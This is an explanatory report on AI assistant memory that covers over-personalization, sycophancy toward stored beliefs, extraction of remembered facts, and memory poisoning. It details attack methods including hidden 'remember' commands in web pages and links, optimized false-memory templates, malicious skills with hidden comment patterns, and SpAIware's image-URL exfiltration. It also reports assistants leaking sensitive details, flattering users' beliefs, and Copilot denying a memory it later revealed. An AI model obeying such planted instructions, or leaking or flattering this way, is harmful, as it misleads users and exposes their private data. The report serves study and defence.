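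### When memory distorts the answer

Del Rosario's chatbot gave him worse answers because it remembered his divorce, though it didn't tell anyone else about it. Researchers call this problem over-personalization. Pulipaka and colleagues tested for two forms of it. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model goes along with the user's stored beliefs or self-image when it should give an objective answer. For instance, if the store contains Tom's belief that pensions are a scam, the assistant might steer him away from them when he asks how people usually save for retirement.

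The benchmark has 200 samples for each problem and 100 in which the model should use a memory. Each sample pairs a question with 4 to 16 memories. The table shows failure rates for five of the 18 models.

| Model | Cross-domain leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
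| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 91.0% | 100% | 12.0% |

Users of these models would see lower failure rates in everyday conversation, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched automatically for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also counted a leakage or sycophancy sample as a failure if any of three replies went wrong. GPT-4o leaked little but missed helpful memories more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and almost always used the helpful ones, so a model doesn't have to ignore its memories to avoid using them in the wrong context.

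The researchers also checked whether the memories caused the failures. When they paired each question with memories from a different sample, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Switching memory off also substantially reduced sycophancy. In some failures, the model did the reverse of the ADHD example and applied the user's own characteristics to another person in the question.

One remedy is to show the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues included only those whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.6 cut average leakage from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But it also removed nearly all the memories, so the models failed to use helpful ones 97% of the time, up from 20%. When a second model chose the memories instead, leakage fell from 50% to 31% and sycophancy was almost unchanged, while the rate of missed helpful memories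 rose from 19% to 27%.

### Sorting the same memories under headings

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried to reduce leakage without removing any memories. Their work, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, used seven models and the same benchmark. The usual format gives the model one unsorted list. They had a model sort the list in three different ways:

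- Fixed domains divided the memories among 11 headings, such as health, employment, education and finance.
- Dynamic domains used the same headings but let the sorting model add others when several memories didn't fit.
- A tree divided each heading into subheadings, such as "conditions" and "medications" under health.

The wording of the memories stayed the same, and the assistant could still read all of them. The table compares two of these formats with other remedies. A restrictive instruction tells the model to ignore memories unless it clearly needs them.

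| What the model received | Cross-domain leakage | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| One unsorted list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Fixed domains | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Dynamic domains | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Unsorted list with a restrictive instruction | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Dynamic domains with a restrictive instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Only memories above a similarity threshold of 0.5 | 24.4% | 71.3% |

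Dynamic domains reduced leakage in all seven models, by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and slightly improved the use of helpful memories. Fixed domains helped six of the seven. The tree reduced leakage by only 4.2 points, despite its extra level of detail. Headings are cheap, since sorting the memories for all 500 samples cost $0.35 to $6.11, depending on the model. But a model with dynamic domains still failed nearly half the leakage tests, and the restrictive instruction had a much larger effect.

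Sycophancy fell only from 96.5% to about 95%. This makes sense because a heading can indicate that a belief is about money, but not that it is wrong.

Sorting also has risks, because some memories belong under two headings and others make sense only next to the memories around them. Hannoon and colleagues chose not to use Mireshghallah and colleagues' data partly for this reason. One profile in that data contains the sentence "She began weekly therapy sessions" a few lines after it introduces the user's girlfriend. If the software moves only that sentence to the health section, the model may read it as being about the user. A memory writer can prevent this by naming the person in every record.

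### Getting stored facts out

In the cases above, the assistant revealed facts that nobody asked for. Someone can also deliberately try to obtain such facts, by using the account or by getting the assistant to send them through a connected tool.

For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal details each and had them mention the details in ordinary conversations. They chose unusual details so that a correct answer would probably come from memory rather than a guess. Then they deleted the chats, left the long-term memory in place, and tried several kinds of request.

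Averaged across the assistants, asking directly for a detail produced it 23.8% of the time, and setting a task that required the detail produced it 24.5% of the time. A made-up scenario that claimed authority and urgency worked only 11.8% of the time. So a person with access to the account usually doesn't need tricks to get details out of the assistant.

Different requests also produced different facts. In one case, Copilot's answer to a direct question was that it didn't have the user's date of birth, but it gave the date in response to another kind of request. Asking an assistant what it remembers is therefore a poor way to check its memory. ChatGPT's memory page showed about 40% of the details, while specific questions produced about 71%. Jarin and colleagues attribute this difference to hidden memory, although some of it might come from chats that the company hadn't fully removed.

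An assistant can send a remembered fact to someone outside the account through a connected tool such as email. Jarin and colleagues tested this only on Gemini, because the other assistants didn't send emails on their own during the experiment. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in the received email but not in the conversation that led to it. Gemini leaked the detail in 31.9% of attempts, and it leaked 59 of the 83 details at least once. The leaked details included a home address, an immigration status and a medical procedure after a miscarriage.

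These attempts were designed to draw out particular facts, so a leak rate of nearly a third should not be expected in ordinary emails. The test also covered only one product, with invented users. Still, it shows that a stored fact can leave the account without the sender typing it. Gemini leaked only 10% of identifiers such as passport numbers, but a much larger share of medical and family history. A filter that looks for strings of digits would also miss that history.

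### One letter, 40 facts

Suppose Ruth's store holds 40 facts when she asks for a letter applying to be a warehouse supervisor. Three would help: she ran the stockroom of a garden centre for six years, introduced a barcode system there, and has a diploma in logistics. Another 12 should stay out of the letter, including that she takes lithium and that her sister had a miscarriage. The remaining 25 are harmless but irrelevant, like her preference for short replies.

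The simplest approach is to give the model all 40. Alternatively, the retriever could supply the ten whose embeddings are nearest to the request. It would probably find the stockroom job and the diploma but might miss the barcode system, which doesn't sound much like a job application. It would also find four facts that relate to work but shouldn't reach an employer:

- Ruth once took two months' sick leave for depression.
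- She had a dispute with her manager over unpaid overtime.
- She wants a job with good maternity pay.
- She needs a higher salary to clear a debt.

A third approach gives the model only the employment partition, which contains six facts, including the stockroom job, the barcode system, the sick leave and the dispute. The diploma is stored under education, so the model doesn't receive it.

The table estimates the chance that the letter reveals at least one fact it shouldn't. The first estimate assumes each unsuitable fact the model reads has a 2% chance of appearing. The second assumes 10% for the four work-related facts and 1% for the other eight. These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the facts as independent.

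| Facts supplied | Helpful facts (of 3) | Unsuitable facts | Risk if all are equally likely to appear | Risk if work-related facts are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 3 | 12 | 22% | 39% |
| Nearest 10 | 2 | 4 | 8% | 34% |
| Employment partition (6) | 2 | 2 | 4% | 19% |
| Employment and education (9) | 3 | 2 | 4% | 19% |

The last column is probably closer to how models behave, because GPT-5 tends to overshare within the right subject. On that estimate, retrieving the nearest ten facts is almost as risky as retrieving all 40, because similarity search selects the facts a model is likely to include. Retrieving only the employment partition halves the risk but leaves out the diploma. Adding the education partition restores the diploma without increasing the risk in this case.

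The remaining risk comes from the sick leave and the dispute. If a label keeps those two records out of messages to employers, the model can write the letter from seven suitable facts. The letter may still omit needed facts, since the models in Mireshghallah and colleagues' test used only about half of them even when they had access to everything.

### Choosing the controls

Ruth's letter uses partitions more strictly than Hannoon and colleagues did, because the model can read only the partitions it receives. This gives better protection, but a wrong guess about the subject can hide something important, such as Ruth's allergy. The short list of critical facts guards against this if the software loads it for any question about health, food or drink.

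Expiry dates help with facts that go out of date. A memory writer can set the date based on how long each kind of fact usually lasts, so that "training for a marathon" expires after the race while a penicillin allergy never does. For facts in between, such as a current medicine, the assistant should ask on the expiry date whether the record is still right, because silently dropping it could be dangerous. An expiry date wouldn't have helped the injured runner before race day, or Del Rosario, whose divorce was still a fact.

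Del Rosario needed a limit on where the chatbot could use the fact. A sensitivity label can provide this if it lists permitted uses, such as "travel planning only". Jarin and colleagues recommend leaving low-risk memories easily accessible and requiring consent or a PIN for riskier ones. The label should control what the software gives the model, because the model may ignore a label that is only an instruction in the prompt. Google says users can now keep personalization on while blocking particular information from coming up again, which lets them add such a limit after something has gone wrong.

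Users also need to know which memories an answer drew on. In an example from Hindustan Times, someone mentions money worries, and weeks later the chatbot steers them towards better-paid jobs that may suit them less. The advice looks impartial, so the user has no reason to question it. If the reply included the note "Used: worried about money", the user could ask for another answer without that memory. The software can reliably list the records it supplied, but it can't easily identify which of them changed the answer. Offering to answer again without any memories would let the user compare the two answers.

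Before sending an email or other message, the assistant should show the user which stored facts the draft contains. A second model can compare the draft with the store and mark any matches, much as the judge did in Mireshghallah and colleagues' test. This check requires an extra model call but catches leaks while the user can still prevent them.

None of these controls does much about sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues got their best balance between safety and usefulness when they instructed models never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. The researchers also suggest not storing or reusing the memories that cause trouble. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, has drafted legislation on chatbot safety for teenagers that would require memory to be wiped between sessions, so that a chatbot can't build on a harmful state of mind. This would prevent the problem from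 carrying over, but it would also erase every useful memory the chatbot had of the teenager.

Separate profiles are the best remedy for shared accounts. Ruth and her partner would each have their own store, and the assistant would check who was using it before opening either one. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) propose tying memories to the people entitled to receive them. One person can also keep several profiles. Del Rosario eventually used different chatbots for different parts of his life and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive. Profiles would let him use one assistant instead, but he would have to choose the right profile each time, and facts such as an allergy would need to be in all of them.

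## How outside text becomes a false memory

Ruth's assistant reads text that Ruth didn't write, including web pages, attachments and other people's emails. Some of that text can end up in the memory store as if it were a fact about her. Suppose she asks for a summary of an article on sinus infections, and someone has planted text in it that leads the assistant to save a record that Ruth trusts a certain online pharmacy. A month later she asks where to get a prescription filled, and the assistant recommends that pharmacy. The article is no longer in the context window, so Ruth has no reason to connect it with the advice.

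Memory poisoning is security researchers' term for causing an assistant to store false or unauthorised content that influences later conversations. In laboratory tests, such attempts changed later behaviour from almost never to about three quarters of the time. The rate depended most on whether the later question was about the same subject as the false record, but also on the model and how the system saved and retrieved records.

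### One write is enough

Memory poisoning often starts with a prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction. The model receives the company's instructions, the user's words and the article as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that format reliably separates instructions from other text. But an ordinary prompt injection works only while the planted text is in the context window, so the article stops influencing the model when Ruth opens a new chat.

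An attacker needs to write a false record to memory only once. After that, the retriever supplies the record, and the model treats it as something already known about Ruth.

Dash and colleagues describe an attack as a triple (x, C, t), where x is the text the attacker plants, C is the write channel through which it reaches the store, and t is the statement the attacker wants saved. The write succeeds if the store afterwards contains t or a paraphrase of it. The attack matters only if the retriever then supplies the record in a later conversation and the model acts on it. The write rate, retrieval rate and use rate are the shares of attempts that pass each stage.

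The attacker in the study is an outsider who can only put text where the assistant will read it. This person can't read or edit the store, see the company's instructions or send messages as the user.

### Four ways into the store

Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what triggers the write and who decides its content.

| Channel | What triggers a write | Who decides the content |
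|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction to remember something | Whoever wrote the instruction |
| Standing policy | Incoming text that seems to fit a general rule about what to save | The model, judging what fits the rule |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model, following instructions for summarizing |
| Task into procedure | A finished task that looks worth repeating | The agent, judging what is reusable |

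Ruth uses the first channel when she tells her assistant to remember her dentist's name. The assistant saves what the command specifies without further reasoning, so it may also obey a command someone else wrote. The simplest attack puts the command in a web page or email. A subtler attack adds a condition, so that the assistant saves the false memory only when the user next gives a natural reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion.

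An attacker does not need to command an agent to save something if the agent already has a standing policy of saving such information. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, has instructions to save information that is relevant or important, so a false statement about the world or the user only has to look relevant. The attacker can also invent a record of a past task, formatted like the agent's own notes on what worked, and the agent may later copy the method. Mistral's rule that Vibe saves only what the user has explicitly stated is much narrower, but it still depends on the model correctly distinguishing the user's words from other text.

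In compaction, the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can repeat or reword a claim across several documents until it survives into the summary. Long documents also fill the context window sooner, which gives the attacker some control over when compaction happens. The summary may then put the claim next to Ruth's own statements, with no sign that it came from a web page. ChatGPT recorded a trip to Turkey that Khemani had planned but never took, and no attacker was involved. A process that can make that mistake can also attribute a website's claim to the user.

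The fourth channel exists in agents that write procedures for themselves, often called skills. If an outsider gets an extra step into a task and the task succeeds, the agent may save that step with the rest. Dash and colleagues argue that the damage can grow in agents that refine their own skills. Every run that finishes without an error seems to confirm the procedure, and later steps may come to depend on the planted one. (If the user asks the agent to turn a task into a skill, they count it as an explicit command, because her instruction triggered the write.)

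### Measuring the write and the effect

To test these channels, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 cases covering six classes of attack and seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and file handling. In each case, an agent does a task that exposes it to planted text containing a false statement. The researchers then check whether the statement is in the agent's memory store. If it is, they start a new session with a related question and check whether the agent's reply or action reflects the statement. Another language model judges the results.

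They tested OpenClaw and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "used" means the share of stored false memories that later changed the agent's behaviour.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used | Hermes: written | Hermes: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
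| Repetition before compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact that fits the policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful step in a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The study's headline figures are an attack success rate of 50.46% and a retrieval success rate (RSR) of 41.05%. Each is the midpoint between two very different agents, so neither figure describes either agent. The names are also misleading. The attack success rate measures only how often the agent saved the false statement. RSR is the share of those saved statements that changed the agent's behaviour, which requires the agent to both retrieve the statement and use it.

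Multiplying the two rates in each row gives the share of all attempts that changed later behaviour. Averaged over the attack classes, this share is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely, and its memory needs compacting after only 2,200 characters. It also puts a snapshot of its memory into the instructions for every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. An assistant that loads its memory in every session will load the false record about the pharmacy each time, along with Ruth's allergy.

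These rates come from a single model. For email, web browsing and the messaging service Slack, the researchers also supplied the planted text in a block labelled as outside data, with an instruction not to trust it. A real web page carries no such warning, so an agent might save more planted text from one.

### False statements with no instruction in them

Software that screens for prompt injection looks for instructions to the model. It can catch a command to save something, but a planted sentence may only state that patients of Ruth's clinic use a particular pharmacy, which has the same form as thousands of true sentences. A filter would need information about the clinic to recognise the sentence as false, and would also have to detect that the assistant was about to save it to recognise the danger.

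Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, uses a 70-billion-parameter model as a guard. It caught 84.4% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or similar patterns but only 42.5% of those that looked like legitimate content. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not change the second figure. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, raised its detection of the disguised attacks from 18.3% to 46.7%.

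### A document now, a changed answer later

Commercial assistants running on newer models can also save false memories from documents. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), a different study from *PersistBench*, tested this with 700 pairs, each matching a document with a false memory about the user that the attack tried to plant. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings, patents and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to influence conversation, such as an invented belief or favourite brand, and in the other 200, the actions of an agent with tools.

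One language model wrote the planted text and another explained why each failed version hadn't worked, so that the first could improve it. The result was a template that could carry any false memory in any document. The researchers could also reword the false memory m to make it easier to retrieve. Given n questions q that the user might plausibly ask later, they looked for the wording that maximized

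(1/n) Σ cos(e(m), e(qᵢ))

where e is the embedding. This is the same similarity measure that finds Ruth's penicillin record when she asks about amoxicillin. The attacker only has to guess the subjects of her future questions.

The table gives results for five of the six models. The write rates are for assistants that save their own memories. The end-to-end rates are shares of all attempts, including those that failed at the first stage, and apply when the later question was related to the false memory.

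| Model | Write rate, conversation | Write rate, actions | End to end, conversation | End to end, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory about conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant to false memories about actions, which succeeded in 15 of 200 cases. That count apparently includes any case in which at least one of several templates worked, since the 6.5% in the table is only 13 cases. When Claude didn't save a memory, it often told the user that the document contained a hidden instruction, which gives someone like Ruth a reason to distrust the article. Most other models ignored the text without telling the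 user.

A model's write rate also depends on the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the formats used for Claude or Gemini. Rates also fell when a separate program wrote the memories. That program received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so it could save a false claim only if the claim appeared in the reply. For conversation goals, this lowered GPT-5.5's write rate to 75.0% and Claude's to 13.6%. In a smaller test, the separate program saved 24.3% of the false memories when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 63.8% when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

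To measure later effects, the researchers took 400 of the goals and started new conversations or agent tasks without the document, so only the memory store could carry the false information forward. Half the new requests were related to the false memory and half were not.

The abstract gives 60–89% as the share of retrieved memories that led to the attacker's intended action, but the introduction gives the same range as the retrieval rate. The results tables support the abstract. For related agent tasks, the retrieval rate was 94–98%, and the share of retrieved memories that led to the intended action ranged from 60% for Claude to 89% for Gemini.

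The end-to-end rates in the table combine all three stages, with a separate model (the "external memory manager") choosing which records to retrieve. For related questions, the rates were 41.0–73.9% for conversation and 3.0–66.0% for actions. For unrelated questions, they were at most 1% for conversation and 5% for actions. The false pharmacy record is therefore likely to matter when Ruth asks about a prescription, but very unlikely to when she wants help with a job application.

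This protection depends on the retriever. A search that always returned the five most similar records retrieved false memories about actions at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to how similar agent requests are to one another. A planted rule about handling files looks fairly relevant to almost anything an agent does with files.

Among the conversation goals, false memories that promoted a brand had the most influence, closely followed by invented personal attributes. Models often treated an invented health condition or religious practice as a firm requirement. A system that takes users' allergies seriously will probably do the same with a false one.

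### Combining the three rates

An invented example shows how the rates combine. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, the assistant saves the false memory in 97% of them, the retriever later supplies 70% of the saved memories, and the model acts on 75% of those it receives. That leaves 970 attempts after the first stage, 679 after the second and about 509 after the third:

0.97 × 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 0.51

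The multiplication is valid because each rate counts only the cases that got through the stage before:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(used, given written and retrieved)

Rates from separate experiments usually don't meet this condition. Suppose the retriever always works and half of an attacker's false memories are bland, while the other half are alarming. The assistant saves all the bland ones but acts on only 20% of them. It saves only 20% of the alarming ones but acts on every one in its store. A test of saving across all the memories gives an average rate of 60%. A test of use, with all the memories put into the store by hand, also gives 60%. Multiplying the two rates gives 36%, but only 20% of attempts succeed, because the memories the assistant saves most often are the ones it acts on least.

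Something like this happens with real models. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, goals that involved stealing data were among the hardest to get into memory, but once they were stored, agents acted on them more often than on any other kind.

Multiplying the separate rates can also underestimate success. For Claude's conversation goals, the separately measured rates were 64.2%, 91% and 69%, which multiply to about 40%. When the researchers linked the stages case by case, they found a success rate of 52%. Claude had used 83% of the retrieved memories that it had been willing to save, so willingness to save and willingness to use may be correlated. Some of the gap may be chance, since the linked result is based on 100 goals.

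Averaging over different systems causes the same problem. Multiplying MPBench's two headline figures gives 20.7%, but the average over its two agents, calculated attack by attack, is 24.0%. The product of the headline figures is too low because one agent, Hermes, did worse than the other at both stages.

### Attackers with more access

Earlier attacks reached high success rates, but they relied on an attacker who could do more than leave text in a document. *AgentPoison* (2024) searches for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into a small region of the embedding space. The attacker puts poisoned records in the same region, so the retriever finds them whenever the trigger appears. The method worked on three agents and didn't require training a model. But it needs direct access to the memory, as Dash and colleagues point out, and the trigger must also appear in a later request.

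MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't need write access. The attacker sends the agent a series of crafted questions, and the agent saves the false record while answering them. According to *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027), this works only if one agent serves several users. A company's support agent may do so, but Ruth's assistant takes messages only from Ruth. The person who planted text in the sinus article could use neither method. And if an intruder could edit her store directly, they could add the record about the pharmacy without tricking the assistant.

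### What happens over many sessions

The tests so far cover only one later conversation, but a personal assistant has hundreds, and each one changes the store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text through 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions, built from tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. In each sequence, the text appeared once, in a tool's output, and the agent then carried on with ordinary tasks.

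They compared five open-source memory systems on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows the share of all later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. For the second column, another model tuned the text using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. An attacker might know which open-source system a company uses, but this is more help than Dash and colleagues give their outside attacker.

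| Memory system | What it stores | Plain text | Tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | Entities and the relations between them | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | Layers, including a core that is always in context | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to records of whole sessions | 20.4% | 29.8% |

False content in a memory store doesn't always influence later sessions. Graphiti kept some form of the plain text in more than 98% of runs but supplied it in only a third of later sessions. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues examined, the store contained the planted text word for word, but the retriever returned only short facts about relations, which left it out. Yang and colleagues define RSR as the share of all later sessions in which the retriever supplies the false content, whatever the agent then does,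 so their figure can't be compared with MPBench's RSR.

When the text was tuned, all five systems did what the attacker wanted more often in later tasks than in the task where the text first appeared. For A-MEM, the rates were 44% in later tasks and 19% in the first. An engineer who watches only the first session could conclude that an attack had failed even though the text was saved in memory and could still work later.

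False content can also multiply. If Ruth's assistant recommends the pharmacy, the memory writer may record the recommendation, and the store then has two entries favouring the pharmacy. Yang and colleagues use "persistence" for the survival of the original record and "propagation" for the creation of new records that repeat it. In A-MEM, new copies played a part in 40% of the sessions that retrieved the plain text and 63% of those that retrieved the tuned text. The model may interpret several matching records as an established habit, and deleting only the first leaves the rest.

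The attack weakens over time and when the memory already holds many other records. In the longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the effect faded after 30 sessions in every system except Letta, which always keeps its core memory in the model's context. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, the share of later tasks affected fell in every system, to between 0% and 5.3%, because the false record had more competition at retrieval. Letta, one of the worst systems in the first test, had no successful attacks.

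With the harmless history in place, Memora did what the attacker wanted in 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of runs included at least one such task, so even a low rate per task can affect many users over time. Tests on an empty store probably overstate the danger for someone who has used an assistant for a year, but that person is still at some risk.

### Opinions from a social media feed

A false memory can be about something other than the user, such as an opinion about a product or politician that the assistant later repeats as advice. Seo and colleagues, whose paper is set for the 2027 Web Conference, built a simulated social network from public Reddit discussions and had OpenClaw summarize its trending posts every day. The attacker posted comments that joined the discussion and then drifted into an opinion on the target topic, without including any instructions.

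The attack also requires the user to install a summarizing skill, an add-on that the attacker has published on an online marketplace. The attacker's comments contain a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of synonyms. The skill tests for this pattern and has the agent save each matching comment with a note on which future decisions it is relevant to. Because the opinion is in the comments and the rule for saving it is in the skill, each looks harmless when inspected alone.

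When six smaller models with poisoned memory were asked for an opinion or a recommendation, 97.9% of their answers on average favored the attacker's position, compared with 17.9% when their memory was clean. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 41.8% to 91.0%. A language-model filter flagged 7 of the 7,000 comments, but it flagged all of them when the researchers put an explicit instruction in front of each one.

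The comments had little effect unless the attacker's skill was installed. When the researchers removed the synonym pattern and the special way of recording comments, the agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash took the attacker's side in 3% to 22% of answers, depending on the topic. An agent with a clean memory and no attack did so in 6.5% to 45% of answers, and it agreed with the attacker more often than the attacked agent did in three of the four topics. The headline rates therefore apply to people who install a malicious skill, not to everyone whose agent reads social media.

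Ordinary comments that nobody wrote to influence an AI may still have some effect on one. In a preliminary test with real Reddit discussions, the agent's answers leaned in a given direction 45.0% of the time with an empty memory and 55.0% after it had saved a summary of all the comments. When it kept only the comments on one side, the figure rose to 73.3%.

A model's existing knowledge gives it some protection against false memories. Seo and colleagues planted support for 200 conspiracy claims about historical events. The model had almost always rejected these claims beforehand, but it agreed with 28% of them afterwards. When the researchers replaced famous names with invented ones, the figure rose to 63%. A model learns nothing about Ruth in training, so it has no such knowledge to contradict a false record of her favourite pharmacy.

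### From chosen attacks to ordinary use

Pulipaka and colleagues chose the false memories, refined the planted text and wrote later questions to fit, and each choice affects the results. They also tested a simpler attack from earlier work, which hides the instruction in a fake user review. With this attack, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 4.2% of conversation cases, compared with 99.8% with the researchers' own template, although Kimi K2.6 still saved it in 62.8%. Real attackers' success would depend on how much effort they put in, which can't be determined from laboratory rates.

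Simulated users are also more passive than real ones. They don't notice an unexpected message that the assistant has updated its memory, look through their saved facts, or object when the assistant mentions a pharmacy they have never heard of, which makes the risk look higher in tests than in ordinary use. But they also don't spend years connecting new apps and sending their assistant to unfamiliar websites, which makes the risk look lower.

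Pulipaka and colleagues tried some attacks by hand on the public websites of commercial assistants. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The researchers had chosen these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the result shows that such attacks can also work on real products, but not that 96% of new attempts would succeed. For Claude, a success rate that high would contradict the main results.

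The largest unknown is how often an assistant reads planted text. Suppose Ruth's assistant reads 2,000 outside documents a year, and each attack has the 51% chance of success from the invented example. She can expect about one successful attack a year if one document in 1,000 contains an attack, but only about one a century if one in 100,000 does.

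## Memory poisoning found in deployed assistants

Businesses are trying to get assistants to remember and recommend them. In February 2026 Microsoft reported finding 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, over 60 days that told an assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to store its advertising. This is the best evidence so far that people attempt memory poisoning outside laboratories. Security researchers have also planted memories in ChatGPT, Gemini and other products, but nobody has published a confirmed case of an outsider changing the memory of a user who wasn't part of a test.

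### A summary with a second request

Microsoft's team came across memory poisoning while studying other kinds of prompt injection, according to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. Some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that sent the assistant other instructions along with the request for a summary.

Most major assistants accept links that contain a message. When someone opens such a link, the software enters the text after "?q=" in a new chat. A website can use this honestly, to let readers get a summary from their own assistant. In the links Microsoft found, the message also included an instruction to remember the website or company.

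Suppose Ruth clicks one of these buttons on an article about sinus infections. Her assistant opens with a request to summarize the page and remember a pharmacy as a trusted source on medicines. Microsoft says such requests run automatically, so Ruth doesn't have to press "send". She gets her summary, and the assistant may also save a record about the pharmacy. She could have found the extra request by hovering over the button and reading the whole link, but few people do that.

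In Dash and colleagues' terms, this is an explicit command. A filter that checks web pages for hidden instructions could miss it, because the command arrives where Ruth's own words normally appear. Only the surrounding software can detect that the text came from a link.

Most of the prompts were instructions to treat a site as a trusted or authoritative source. They came from businesses in finance, health, law, marketing and other fields, including one security vendor. In the most aggressive cases, businesses tried to store complete advertising copy, including a product's features, in the assistant's memory. Microsoft saw attempts aimed at assistants including Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

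Ready-made tools make this easy. CiteMET, a free software package, supplies code for the buttons, and website plugins do the same. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* also describes AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links with one click. The makers advertise these tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory", which is similar to improving a website's search ranking.

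### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft counted distinct prompts in emailed links but didn't report how many emails contained them, how many people clicked, or how many assistants saved anything. A single prompt could have reached any number of people. The count also leaves out website buttons whose links never appeared in the email traffic, so more companies may be doing this. Microsoft calls the practice a growing trend, but a single 60-day count isn't enough to establish growth.

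Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. In its own test, using an invented website, ProductivityHub, it got one assistant to save a memory from such a link. Its examples of damage, such as a business that loses its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

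Some later reports got the numbers wrong. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, gives the number of companies as "over 50". Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* correctly reports 50 prompts and 31 organizations. The OECD entry also claims that harm occurred, on the grounds that Microsoft tracked real attempts, but an attempt isn't evidence of harm or even of a saved memory.

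### ChatGPT in 2024

Johann Rehberger, whose work on ChatGPT's memory Willison drew on, began testing the feature soon after OpenAI introduced it. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, examines three ways to plant a memory: connected apps, uploaded files and web pages. He reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one.

In June he sent OpenAI a more serious demonstration, which he describes in Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. It worked in four steps:

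1. The user asked ChatGPT to read an untrusted web page or document.
2. Hidden text made ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory.
3. In every later chat, the instruction made ChatGPT add an image from the attacker's server to its replies, with the conversation's text in the image's address.
4. The user's app requested the image, which sent that text to the attacker.

The image could be invisible, and the user didn't have to approve the memory. OpenAI already had a check for such image addresses in the web version of ChatGPT, but the macOS app was still vulnerable.

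OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the app stopped the leak through images, but Rehberger warned that websites and documents could still create memories. He also showed, in Embrace the Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, that a planted memory could stop ChatGPT from working in chat after chat until the user deleted the memory.

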